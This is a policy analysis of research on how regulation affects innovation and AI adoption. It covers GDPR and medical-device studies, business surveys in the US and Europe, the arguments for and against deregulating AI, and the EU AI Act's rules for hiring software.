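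Some evidence suggests that American investors did pull back from European companies. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that American investors less often invested alone in a European company or led a group investing in one. An earlier version by Jia, Jin and colleagues found that Americans made fewer European deals overall, and that joint investments, particularly those led by Europeans, offset part of the decline.

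The GDPR's effect on mobile apps looks larger but is less certain. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps and halved the number of new ones. The number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, so the missing apps included some that users would have wanted. The same summary reports that European apps became less intrusive.

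*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) objects that the study had no control group and lacked a key variable, and so probably overestimates the exits. If Google had cleared out abandoned apps in the same months, a researcher could not tell those removals from withdrawals caused by the law without a group of apps that the GDPR did not affect. The objection is serious enough that "a third of apps" should not be used as a measure of what privacy law costs.

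### Delays for the first device of its kind

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, compared the first company to enter a new category of medical device with the companies that followed. The first entrants spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process, which implies about 28 months for them and 21 for the followers. Stern estimated the cost of the delay at 7% or more of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

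Small companies appear to avoid going first. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that the share of companies short of money was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. It attributes the delay to uncertainty about what the regulator will require, not to the novelty of the product. If that is right, the FDA could shorten the delay by publishing clear requirements for a new category, without requiring less evidence. Stern's comparison includes only companies that went through the approval process, so it cannot show how many devices were never developed because of regulation.

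### What American firms say

The U.S. Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. In the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% said they did, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the average over six recent surveys was 40.7%, according to a calculation from figures published in October in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

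Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable. Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked firms only whether they used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. It then asked about AI in any business function, and the share was 17% to 20% between December and May, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Much of the apparent doubling therefore came from the new wording. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of businesses responded to the detailed questions the bureau added that winter, though that still produced about 117,000 responses.

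Few American firms cite regulation as a reason for not using AI. In the winter of 2023–24, the Census Bureau asked firms with no plans to use AI for their reasons, and they could choose more than one. About 81% said AI did not apply to their business, while 1.2% chose laws and regulations, the tenth most common of eleven answers. Weighted by employment, the share choosing laws and regulations was 2.5%, so larger firms were more likely to cite them. About 19% of firms did not say AI was inapplicable. Even if every firm that cited laws and regulations was in that group, they would make up only about 6% of it.

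The bureau repeated the question two years later. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that the most common reason was still that AI was not applicable, while about 20% of firms cited safety concerns and a similar share cited a lack of knowledge. In North Carolina, 63% called AI inapplicable, 22% cited privacy or security, and 7% cited cost, according to the state's Department of Commerce. The department's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that firms there use AI at nearly the national rate.

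Use is also high in some heavily regulated industries. Garcia Luna reports that finance and insurance are close behind the leading sectors, where nearly four in ten businesses use AI. In healthcare and social assistance, 27.6% of businesses used AI by early October 2026, three percentage points above the national figure. But a clinic that drafts letters with AI counts as a user even if the law keeps it from using AI for diagnosis.

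The surveys could understate the effect of regulation in other ways. A manager may answer that AI is not applicable to the business when the law requires a person to do its main task. A hospital may not know that a supplier abandoned a useful product because approval would have cost too much. The bureau also cannot survey start-ups that were never founded because of regulation.

### What European firms say

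Legal problems rank higher in Europe. *Artificial Intelligence: what drives adoption in EU countries?* (Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey, 2026) uses surveys by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, covering 24 industries in 15 countries between 2021 and 2025. By 2025, legal uncertainty and worries about data privacy and security had come to rank second among the obstacles to adopting AI.

| Survey | Leading obstacles | Where regulation ranks |
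|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, 2023–24 | AI does not apply; lack of knowledge; privacy or security | Tenth of eleven answers |
| US Census Bureau, 2025–26 | AI does not apply; safety concerns; lack of knowledge | Outside the top three |
| Eurostat, 2025 | Mismatch with the firm's skills, data, systems or needs | Legal uncertainty second, together with data privacy |
| European Central Bank, 2025 | Skill shortages; data privacy; incompatible systems | Appears only through data privacy |

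The last row comes from a European Central Bank survey of about 6,000 euro-area firms. In all of these surveys, a firm that answers "data privacy" may mean that a privacy law forbids its plan or that it fears an AI supplier will leak its customers' data. Repealing the law would help with the first problem but could make the second worse.

The difference between the continents is partly because the surveys cover different firms. The Census Bureau asks every firm with no plans to use AI, including many hairdressers and builders who have never looked into it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* (2026), from the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, covers only firms that did look into it. Skills, legal orientation and data protection are among the four most common reasons those firms gave for not using AI. A company usually discovers a legal problem only once it has a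 project in mind. In the Eurostat data, firms also reported every kind of obstacle more often as AI spread.

Cette and co-authors counted firms' complaints and also checked which ones were associated with low AI adoption across industries. Between 2021 and 2025, firms complained more about the law, but the link between low adoption and legal, ethical and privacy concerns weakened. The link with a lack of skills, data or compatible systems grew stronger.

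They also found that adoption was lower in digitally intensive industries in countries with heavier regulation of digital markets. It was lower, too, where strict dismissal rules applied to industries with high staff turnover, and where regulation limited competition among suppliers of energy, communications and business services. These are associations, and the economists measured digital regulation as of 2018, when it was largely competition policy. None of the results concerns the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. But they suggest that a rule written without AI in mind, such as one that keeps electricity expensive, can affect AI users.

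### Rules that encourage investment or use

Rules can also help a market grow if they help buyers learn which products work. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared medical devices in Europe with those in the United States, where testing requirements were stricter. The American tests raised the cost of entry and delayed new devices, but the data suggest that doctors learned something valuable from them. A hospital choosing between two AI diagnostic programs has a similar problem, since it cannot easily test either one itself.

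Supervised trials may also reassure investors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a claim that companies that completed testing in the British financial regulator's sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, and were authorised in 40% less time than usual. The investment figure is a poor measure of the sandbox's effect, because the regulator admitted promising companies and the figure counts only those that finished. Cornelli and colleagues compared companies that entered the sandbox with companies that did not, and found a far smaller gain.

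The evidence on AI itself is indirect. About a fifth of American firms with no plans to use AI mentioned safety concerns to the Census Bureau. A credible safety rule might reduce those concerns, but the Bureau did not ask whether such a rule would change the firms' minds.

### Does removing a rule reverse the effect?

The most relevant study is Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, which examines types of medical device that FDA moved to a lighter regulatory class, mostly in the 1990s. Rogers compared them with similar types that FDA did not move or moved later. FDA sorts devices into three classes:

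- *Class III*, for high risk, requires clinical trials. Approval costs a company $75 million on average.
- *Class II*, for moderate risk, usually requires proof that the device resembles one already on sale. This costs $24 million on average and takes about ten months.
- *Class I*, for low risk, requires little more than registration, which takes less than a month.

When the FDA moved a type of medical device from Class III to Class II, patent filings tripled relative to the comparison groups, and ten times as many new companies entered the market. Moving a device type from Class II to Class I raised patent filings by 40% and reduced the price of procedures using the device by 25%. Small and inexperienced companies increased their innovation the most.

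Harmful incidents became less frequent after devices moved to Class I. Some rates rose after moves to Class II, though not by enough to rule out chance. Rogers attributes the improvement to lawsuits. Companies had some protection from liability for devices that had gone through FDA's process, and they lost it when the devices moved to Class I. The improvement was greatest among large firms, which cannot escape a big judgment through bankruptcy. Safety did not change noticeably after a later round of deregulation, in which companies had no liability protection to lose.

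This is good evidence that lighter rules can increase innovation without more injuries, but it concerns established products such as soft contact lenses and ventilator tubing. The FDA had years of safety data on them, which it does not have for most AI software. Liability may also work less well for AI if a patient cannot tell whether the doctor or the program made the mistake.

Aghion and co-authors cite a second case, a Spanish reform that relaxed a labour rule for firms above a certain size and was followed by more innovation. Neither case shows how companies respond to a promise not to enforce a rule. They may give such a promise little weight because it is easy to withdraw.

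### Why the gap with Europe does not settle the question

American companies lead Europe's in developing frontier AI models, and American regulation is generally lighter. But the two economies also differ in other ways that affect AI:

- *Capital.* American start-ups can draw on larger venture funds, and the biggest technology companies can pay for data centres from their own profits.
- *Energy.* Electricity for industry is generally cheaper in the United States.
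- *Market size.* An American company can sell to a whole continent in one language, while a European one faces many languages and national legal systems.
- *Talent.* American companies and universities attract researchers from around the world, including from Europe.

A researcher comparing only two economies cannot work out how much of the gap each difference explains. The causes also affect one another, since strict rules may deter investors, and companies short of capital find any compliance cost harder to bear. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports the law scholar Anu Bradford's view that it is overly simplistic to blame Europe's innovation gap on the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large platforms.

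The timing supports Bradford. Google, Amazon and Facebook dominated their markets well before the GDPR took effect in 2018, so that law cannot explain much of the gap. The AI Act cannot explain much of it either, because EU legislators voted in June 2026 to defer its obligations for high-risk systems. Earlier European privacy and labour laws may still have contributed to the gap.

Europe's lag is also less clear in the use of AI than in its development. In the Eurostat data, about 20% of firms in the average industry used AI to analyse text in 2025. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 18% of American firms used AI of any kind that winter, or 32% weighted by employment. Eurostat leaves out most firms with fewer than ten employees, so these figures do not show that Europe is ahead. Estimates of adoption also differ more between surveys of the same continent than between the two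 continents. About 70% of euro-area firms told the European Central Bank that they use AI to some extent, and *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found a similar share among executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

### What would a convincing test look like?

A good test would remove one rule for some companies before others. Suppose that in January 2027 an agency stops requiring a human signature on loan decisions for a randomly chosen half of lenders, then does the same for the rest a year later. The invented figures below show the share of lenders using AI for those decisions.

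| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule waived in 2027 | 20% | 32% | 38% |
| Rule waived in 2028 | 20% | 27% | 38% |

AI use in the first group rises by 12 points in 2027, compared with 7 points among lenders still under the rule, so the waiver accounts for 12 − 7 = 5 points. In 2028, use rises by 11 points in the second group and 6 in the first, which again gives 5. Looking only at the first group would make the waiver's effect seem more than twice as large as it is. The agency would also have to record wrongful refusals and bad loans, since more use of AI is not a benefit in itself.

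The rise in American AI use during 2026 is also hard to attribute to deregulation. Use rose while the government was loosening rules, but models were also improving, and most of the rule changes were not yet final.

There appears to be no published study of this kind on any federal change made since 2025. Most of the changes would be hard to study this way. NHTSA's exemption for Zoox covers one company, and the drone and health-record rules are still proposals. FDA's January 2026 guidance is more promising because it exempted some clinical software from review but not programs that read scans. A researcher could compare the two groups as Rogers did, but would need to count patents or hospital purchases instead of applications, because the exempt programs no longer have to go through FDA.

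State laws are easier to study because they take effect at different times. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) examines state laws on AI-generated campaign material by comparing candidates in a state before and after its law took effect with candidates elsewhere in the same election year. Legislators passed those laws to control a particular use of AI, so a fall in that use would not mean that the laws had accidentally held back the technology. But economists could apply the same method to hiring software in Colorado after January 2027. If Congress later overrode state AI laws, only the states with such laws would lose rules, so the other states could serve as the comparison group.

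## Do the arguments for and against removing rules hold?

People who argue about deregulating AI often have different acts in mind, and an argument that justifies one may not justify the others. An agency can remove a rule that no longer protects anybody, such as the requirement for a brake pedal in a driverless car. It can decline to write a new rule, as the SEC did when it withdrew its proposal on predictive data analytics. Or it can withdraw a working protection, as OMB did when it stopped requiring agencies to tell people that AI had contributed to a decision against them.

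### Old rules forbid safer machines

OSTP makes this argument, as do the advocacy group Alliance for the Future (2025) and *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Fruits, Sperry and Stout, 2025).

1. Many federal rules require a human operator, or equipment that only a human operator needs.
2. Some machines can do the same work at least as safely without either.
3. Forbidding the safer option causes avoidable harm.
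4. Therefore, agencies should remove or rewrite these requirements.

For example, Fruits and colleagues point out that no autonomous system can qualify as a pilot, because a pilot must hold a medical certificate and federal law defines an "airman" as an individual. Some rules of this kind may forbid less than they seem to. Waymo runs driverless cars that have ordinary controls, although this means paying for parts that nobody uses. An aircraft maker, however, cannot meet a medical requirement by adding a part.

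It is harder to establish that the machine is as safe. NHTSA exempted Zoox's robotaxi when there was no federal standard for how well the software drives. Fruits and colleagues answer that regulators should test performance, such as whether a car keeps its lane, avoids obstacles and obeys traffic signals. That is a good answer, but it requires the agency to write a new standard as well as delete the old clause.

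A rule that requires a human operator may also serve more than one purpose. A loan officer's signature, for example, gives the applicant a named person to complain to, which even a more accurate model would not provide. An agency should list everything a rule achieves before calling it obsolete.

### General laws already cover the harms

Fruits and colleagues are the main source for this argument too. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* attributes a similar view to the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, who wants the government only to enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards.

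1. Statutes against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products apply whatever technology a company uses.
2. Most harm from AI falls under one of these statutes.
3. Agencies and courts enforce them.
4. Therefore, the government does not need rules specific to AI unless evidence reveals a gap.

Some cases support the argument that agencies can police the use and marketing of AI without an AI-specific law. In 2023 the EEOC obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, whose recruiting software had allegedly rejected older applicants automatically. In 2025 the FTC finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it could do a lawyer's work.

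Those cases were relatively easy to prove, though. The EEOC alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed an age limit into its software, and the FTC could compare DoNotPay's advertising with its testing. A model that learns from past data to disadvantage older applicants contains no such instruction, so applicants usually have to rely on disparate impact. Fruits and colleagues write that civil rights statutes prohibit discriminatory outcomes, and they cite the EEOC's advice on hiring software. But when they submitted their comments in October 2025, the EEOC had already taken that advice down and Trump had already told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

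Supporters can reply that an unenforced AI law would protect nobody either, which is true if the law only adds another prohibition. But a duty to keep records or notify people makes the existing prohibitions easier to enforce, because rejected applicants no longer have to find out on their own that software was involved.

These statutes also don't cover some dangers. For example, no general consumer or civil rights law requires a developer to test, before release, whether its model could help someone attack a power grid. Fruits and colleagues want regulation to correct a demonstrated failure, and they could accept a narrow law on this subject without giving up that position.

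### Early rules miss their target and protect incumbents

Fruits and colleagues and Thierer also argue that regulators should wait.

1. Regulators know little about how people will use a new technology.
2. Rules based on so little knowledge block useful products and miss harmful ones.
3. Compliance has fixed costs, which weigh most on small firms.
4. A rule is hard to repeal, while an agency that waits can still act later.
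5. Therefore, agencies should gather evidence before they write rules for AI.

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*. Fruits and colleagues illustrate it with a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, in which Congress temporarily barred the FAA from setting most rules to protect the people on board. Companies had to explain the risks to passengers in writing and get their consent. Fruits and colleagues credit this approach with helping a new industry grow while the FAA collected data.

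The comparison between spaceflight and AI is weaker than it looks because space passengers know the risk and choose to take it, while a job applicant rejected by software has made no such choice. The FAA also kept its power to protect people on the ground. Congress extended the original eight-year bar on passenger safety rules several times, so a temporary bar can last longer than first planned.

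Waiting to regulate can also close off choices. If schools or hospitals come to depend on a system they cannot easily replace, a rule may come too late to matter. An agency that worries about a rule outliving its purpose can set it to expire, for example after three years, which leaves the long-term choice open. Fruits and colleagues themselves recommend expiry dates.

Legislators can reduce the burden on small firms by setting a size threshold, as California did in SB 53. But the French study of firms with 49 employees suggests that thresholds reduce innovation among firms just below them. An exemption can also leave out firms whose products could harm many people, since a start-up with ten employees can sell hiring software to a thousand employers.

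Winter and Bullock think AI will be even harder to regulate well than earlier new technologies were. That is a reason to avoid detailed rules about how companies build models, but a poor reason to avoid requiring them to report serious incidents, since reporting requires little foresight and produces the evidence that regulators lack.

### The leader in AI sets the terms

Trump, Senator Cruz and David Sacks have argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead in AI, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'* (2025) describes preserving American superiority as the plan's central purpose.

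1. The country with the most capable AI gains military and economic advantages, and more influence over how others use it.
2. Regulation slows American developers enough to affect which country leads.
3. Rival countries will not slow down as well.
4. Therefore, delay has a security cost, and the government should remove the rules that cause it.

Most of the rules on industry's lists probably don't affect which country leads in AI. The rules requiring paper medication guides and explanations of loan refusals affect companies that use AI, not the few that train frontier models. Even Biden's reporting requirement gave the government no power to stop a release. The economist Furman, in *Regulating AI*, puts the United States well ahead of Europe in AI development, and American developers built that lead with most of these rules in force. Supporters of removing the rules can answer that permits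 for data centres and power lines affect developers directly, and that sales to American businesses help pay for research. Both points are fair, but supporters have to show that they apply to each rule they want removed.

A technical lead is also less valuable if a rival can steal the models or criminals can misuse them. The Trump administration acted on that concern in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's models. Security can therefore be a reason to impose a delay as well as to remove one. Supporters of removing rules may reasonably say that a targeted security check is different from general regulation, but they would then be accepting that some delays are justified.

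A treaty could reduce the pressure to race. Without one, a government that slows down first has no guarantee that others will follow, so the claim about rivals is hard to dismiss.

### Developers do not bear all the harm they cause

This is the standard economic case for regulation, applied to AI by Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*.

1. Companies weigh the harm they expect to pay for, not all the harm their products cause.
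2. AI can do serious harm to people who neither make nor buy it.
3. Some uses are hard to reverse.
4. Therefore, companies adopt AI too fast, and rules that slow the most dangerous uses can make society better off.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. Nobody knows in advance, but each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. If it does come, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. A sector should switch only when

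yearly gain from switching > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*.

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, *η* is the probability that the sector cannot switch back, and *L* is the total future loss if it cannot. Waiting helps because *μ* falls and the gain grows.

Acemoglu and Lensman start with *μ* = 20%, *λ* = 5% and *η* = 50%. The table applies their condition to a sector where the damage after a disaster would be three times the sector's output and the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old. Gains and losses are percentages of what the old technology produces that year.

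| Year | Probability that the technology is disastrous | Yearly gain from switching | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 96% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 13% | 44% |
| 36 | 4.0% | 24% | 23% |

This sector should wait 36 years before switching to the new technology. The safer a sector is, the sooner it should switch, and full adoption across the economy takes about 40 years. If the technology improves 1.8 points a year faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it.

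Companies would switch sooner. Firms in the sector above would switch after 27 years if they expected to bear damage of only 1.7 times their output instead of 3.

These figures don't give a reliable timetable, because the 20% is an assumption, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and Acemoglu and Lensman themselves urge caution. Their result about the order of adoption is more useful. A uniform tax on AI delays adoption in every sector but cannot change which sector adopts it first. That sector may be one whose companies profit while others suffer, such as social media platforms that spread disinformation. Temporarily barring the most dangerous sectors from using AI, while leaving the rest unrestricted, can work better than no regulation.

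One objection is that the model assumes companies keep the full value of what they produce as profit. In practice, customers and competitors gain a lot from a new technology without paying its inventor, so companies may adopt it too slowly. That can offset the neglected harm in some sectors, but not in sectors where most of the harm falls on outsiders and most of the benefit stays with the company.

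The other objection is about how regulators learn. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people discover harm only through use, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

Suppose a product brings a benefit of 1 a year, and there is a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4 a year. The expected result of the first year is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, so a cautious regulator would refuse it. But after a year of full use, the regulator would know whether the product is harmful and could withdraw it if so. The second year is therefore worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 on average. Over both years, ignoring discounting, trying the product is worth 0.5, while waiting is worth 0 and leaves the regulator no better informed.

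If nobody can withdraw the product, however, each year is worth −0.2 and the trial loses 0.4. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, a regulator who expects AI to do more good than harm should start more slowly to learn, while a mildly pessimistic one may still allow a limited start.

The right approach depends on the product. A hospital can test a program that reads X-rays on stored images before using it on patients. But Gans argues that the broader effects of a social media algorithm may appear only after its release. His model supports trials that the regulator can end, provided that companies report what goes wrong, because otherwise the regulator learns little from the product's use.

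### Lawsuits come too late for some harms

The economist Steven Shavell set out the general form of this argument in 1984, long before modern AI.

1. The threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful only if its victims can notice the harm, trace it to the company and collect damages.
2. Harm from AI is often spread thinly, hard to trace or permanent.
3. Therefore, the government needs rules that companies must follow before anyone gets hurt.

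Suppose a lender's model overcharges a million borrowers by $20 each, and a $1 million test would have prevented that $20 million in harm. If only 1% of the borrowers claim their money back, the lender pays $200,000 and saves $800,000 by skipping the test. A class action or a state attorney general can combine the claims, as Massachusetts did with Earnest Operations, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and few people investigate a $20 difference.

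Harm from software is in one respect easier to trace than harm from people. An investigator can rerun a lending model with only the applicant's age changed, which is impossible with a loan officer. This works only if the lender kept that version of the model and the applicant's data. A duty to keep such records would therefore make lawsuits more effective, so someone who prefers lawsuits to detailed regulation has reason to support it.

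Damages cannot bring back someone who has died, and a bankrupt company cannot pay them. In Rogers's study, liability seemed to make medical devices safer, but those were familiar products. Liability can also deter innovation. Gans cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell 35% after a potential extension of product liability. The objection that rules discourage new products therefore applies to liability too.

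### People use what they trust

Khosla and colleagues cite public opinion against deregulation, and OSTP itself accepted that adoption depends on trust.

1. People avoid technology they do not trust.
2. Enforceable rules make people trust AI more.
3. Therefore, removing rules slows adoption.

Polls leave little doubt that Americans favour regulation. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that only 9% put speed first in the 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% preferred to keep safety rules. Newer polls agree:

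- 86% would make AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- 66% want more regulation of AI and 12% want less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The majority includes 61% of Republicans.
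- 64% think AI is developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% and 2%.

Khosla and colleagues also cite an earlier Pew poll in which both the public and AI experts worried more about lax regulation than excessive regulation.

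Competition with China does not seem to change most people's minds. Swartz reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 79% of Americans wanted their country to be ahead, but only about four in ten call leadership in AI extremely or very important, according to Pew Research Center (2026). These polls measure what voters would accept, but they don't test whether regulation would help China.

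These polls provide little information about people's views on individual rules, and Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep. Labow also found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans give high priority to innovation.

Low trust also does not keep people from using AI as consistently as the argument implies. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found that use had risen significantly in a year while trust stayed low. Over the same year, the share who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). About half of adults now use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Trust may still matter more where mistakes are serious and hard to undo, such as a patient taking the wrong dose, than with a free chatbot whose bad answers people can ignore.

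The evidence that rules create trust is thin. Vigers and Lall report that 30% of those who want to keep the rules trust AI, compared with 56% of those who want speed. This suggests that distrust makes people want rules, but it does not show whether the rules then reassure them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a research review, describes a Portuguese survey that identified transparency and strong regulation as most important for building trust in government AI. It also describes a Belgian experiment in which more detailed explanations made automated decisions seem fairer but did not make people more willing to use the system again.

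People may also distrust the regulator. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 67% distrust the government to regulate AI, and 59% distrust companies. Independent testing could avoid both problems. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted the companies to.

The polls therefore support a democratic objection better than they support the claim about adoption. A government that withdraws protections most people want should have a good reason, even if people would keep using AI without them.

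### Industry shapes the list of barriers

Khosla and colleagues make a version of this argument. They accuse OSTP of working toward a conclusion it had already reached, for an industry with financial conflicts of interest.

1. Companies that would gain from removing a rule have the most reason to answer when the government asks for barriers.
2. The people a rule protects are many, and each has little at stake.
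3. Therefore, the answers overstate the costs of rules and leave out their benefits, and the government should not treat them as a list of rules to repeal.

Suppose a rule costs five companies $10 million each and saves ten million customers $10 each. The rule is worth keeping, because it saves $100 million at a cost of $50 million. But each company can easily justify paying a lawyer to oppose it, while no customer would spend a day defending the rule to save $10.

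Khosla and colleagues report that others also answered OSTP, including individuals who asked for legal control over their personal data. But most of these others asked for new safeguards instead of defending rules that companies wanted removed, so OSTP may have heard only one side on a given clause.

A self-interested complaint can still be true, and companies often know best where a rule obstructs them. Their advocates can be less informative. Alliance for the Future asked OSTP to modernise outdated rules in health, energy and logistics without citing any. Fruits and colleagues were much more specific, and disclosed that their organisation receives money from companies with interests on both sides. An agency can check a specific complaint against evidence, no matter who makes it.

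Public comment gives the people a rule protects a chance to correct the record before an agency repeals it. They usually get no such chance when an agency withdraws guidance or stops enforcing a rule, so a one-sided decision is more likely in those cases. Concern about industry influence is a reason to examine new rules as well as removals, because companies can also influence new rules, for instance by supporting requirements that their smaller competitors cannot afford.

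### Which arguments support which kind of removal?

| Argument | Removing an obsolete clause | Declining to write a new rule | Withdrawing a working protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules forbid safer machines | Supports, with a performance test if needed | Little bearing | Does not support |
| General laws cover the harms | Little bearing | Supports, where agencies enforce those laws | Opposes, if the protection is one of those laws |
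| Early rules miss their target | Little bearing, since these rules are old | Supports, where harm is reversible | Supports only if the rule is failing |
| The leader sets the terms | Supports, if the clause slows developers | Supports, if the rule would slow them | Supports only if the delay costs more than the protection is worth |
| Developers do not bear all the harm | No objection | Opposes, for dangerous uses that are hard to reverse | Opposes |
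| Lawsuits come too late | No objection | Opposes, for hidden or permanent harm | Opposes |
| People use what they trust | No objection | Opposes weakly | Opposes |
| Industry shapes the list | Calls for a check that the clause is obsolete | Calls for evidence from both sides | Opposes, unless the people protected have had a say |

The hardest disputes are over whether a rule counts as a barrier at all. Fruits and colleagues, like the Chamber of Commerce, list the duty to explain loan refusals as a barrier. They argue that explanations do not directly advance what they see as the policy's goal, which is similar approval rates for similarly qualified people. On that view the duty is nearly obsolete, but explanations still help applicants who need to correct their records.

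As a compromise, Fruits and colleagues propose letting lenders use a model that nobody fully understands if their explanations meet set standards of testing and documentation. As with the Chamber's safe harbor, the proposal's merit depends largely on what the lender must tell the applicant. If a lender's software wrongly counts a debt that an applicant has repaid, the explanation has to mention the debt. A plausible reason that played no part in the decision would meet the documentation standards but leave the applicant unable to correct the error.

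## How does the American approach compare with rights-based regulation abroad?

The European Union (EU) has made explanations a legal right. Under its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, a job applicant rejected on the basis of a software ranking can ask the employer what part the software played and what the main elements of the decision were. The act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages, and legislators have postponed most of those on hiring until December 2027. Smuha writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules, while most regulators elsewhere have issued ethics guidelines and recommendations.

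Suppose an American company sells the same software for ranking job applications to an employer in Berlin and another in Chicago. The software scores 500 applications, and a recruiter reads the top 20.

### Is the software high-risk?

The AI Act bans a few practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work from their faces. It places detailed duties on *high-risk* systems, requires some others (such as chatbots) to disclose that they are AI, and leaves the rest alone. The high-risk list includes software for recruiting or selecting people because it may repeat past discrimination against women, certain age groups, disabled people and others, according to *Recital 57* of the act.

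A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But one that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them, is always high-risk under the current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has published examples of which hiring tools are high-risk. A tool that names the "top 5 candidates" is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because they use its rankings as a primary input. Tools that schedule interviews or check whether a lawyer belongs to the bar are not high-risk. Some of these examples could change, because the Commission's guidelines on classification, due by February 2026, were still a draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

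The Office of Personnel Management advised American agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact. The European Commission, by contrast, looked at how much recruiters rely on a tool's ranking of applicants in practice, so giving a person the final say does not take the tool off its high-risk list.

### What the developer must do before selling it

Most of the work falls on the developer, which must take these steps before selling the software in Berlin:

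1. Identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until the remaining risk is "acceptable".
2. Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.
3. Test the software against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.
4. Build in automatic logs and controls that let a person understand, override or stop the system.
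5. Write instructions that state how accurate it is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups.
6. Assess whether it meets all the requirements, sign a declaration, add the CE mark found on many European products, and register it in an EU database.

The developer carries out the last assessment itself. Among the uses on the high-risk list, only biometric systems such as face recognition may currently need an outside assessor, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act. No official approves hiring software before sale. The procedure is more like American carmakers certifying their own cars than the FDA approving a drug, though the developer must keep its documents for ten years and show them to regulators who ask.

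The act also sets no maximum error rate or limit on the gap between groups. American employment law is more specific here, because its four-fifths guideline gives employers a number to check.

Testing for bias can be harder in Europe. To compare selection rates by ethnic group, a company needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive and generally bars companies from processing. American employers routinely ask applicants for it. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias if no other data will do, and the Omnibus extended this permission to employers and to developers of other systems. Anyone using the data must protect it, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

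### What the employer must do

The Berlin employer must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the software and keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene, and tell applicants that it is using the software to help make decisions about them. Before using the software, it must also inform affected workers and their representatives, a duty that covers recruitment software, according to *Deployer obligations* by the Austrian regulator RTR.

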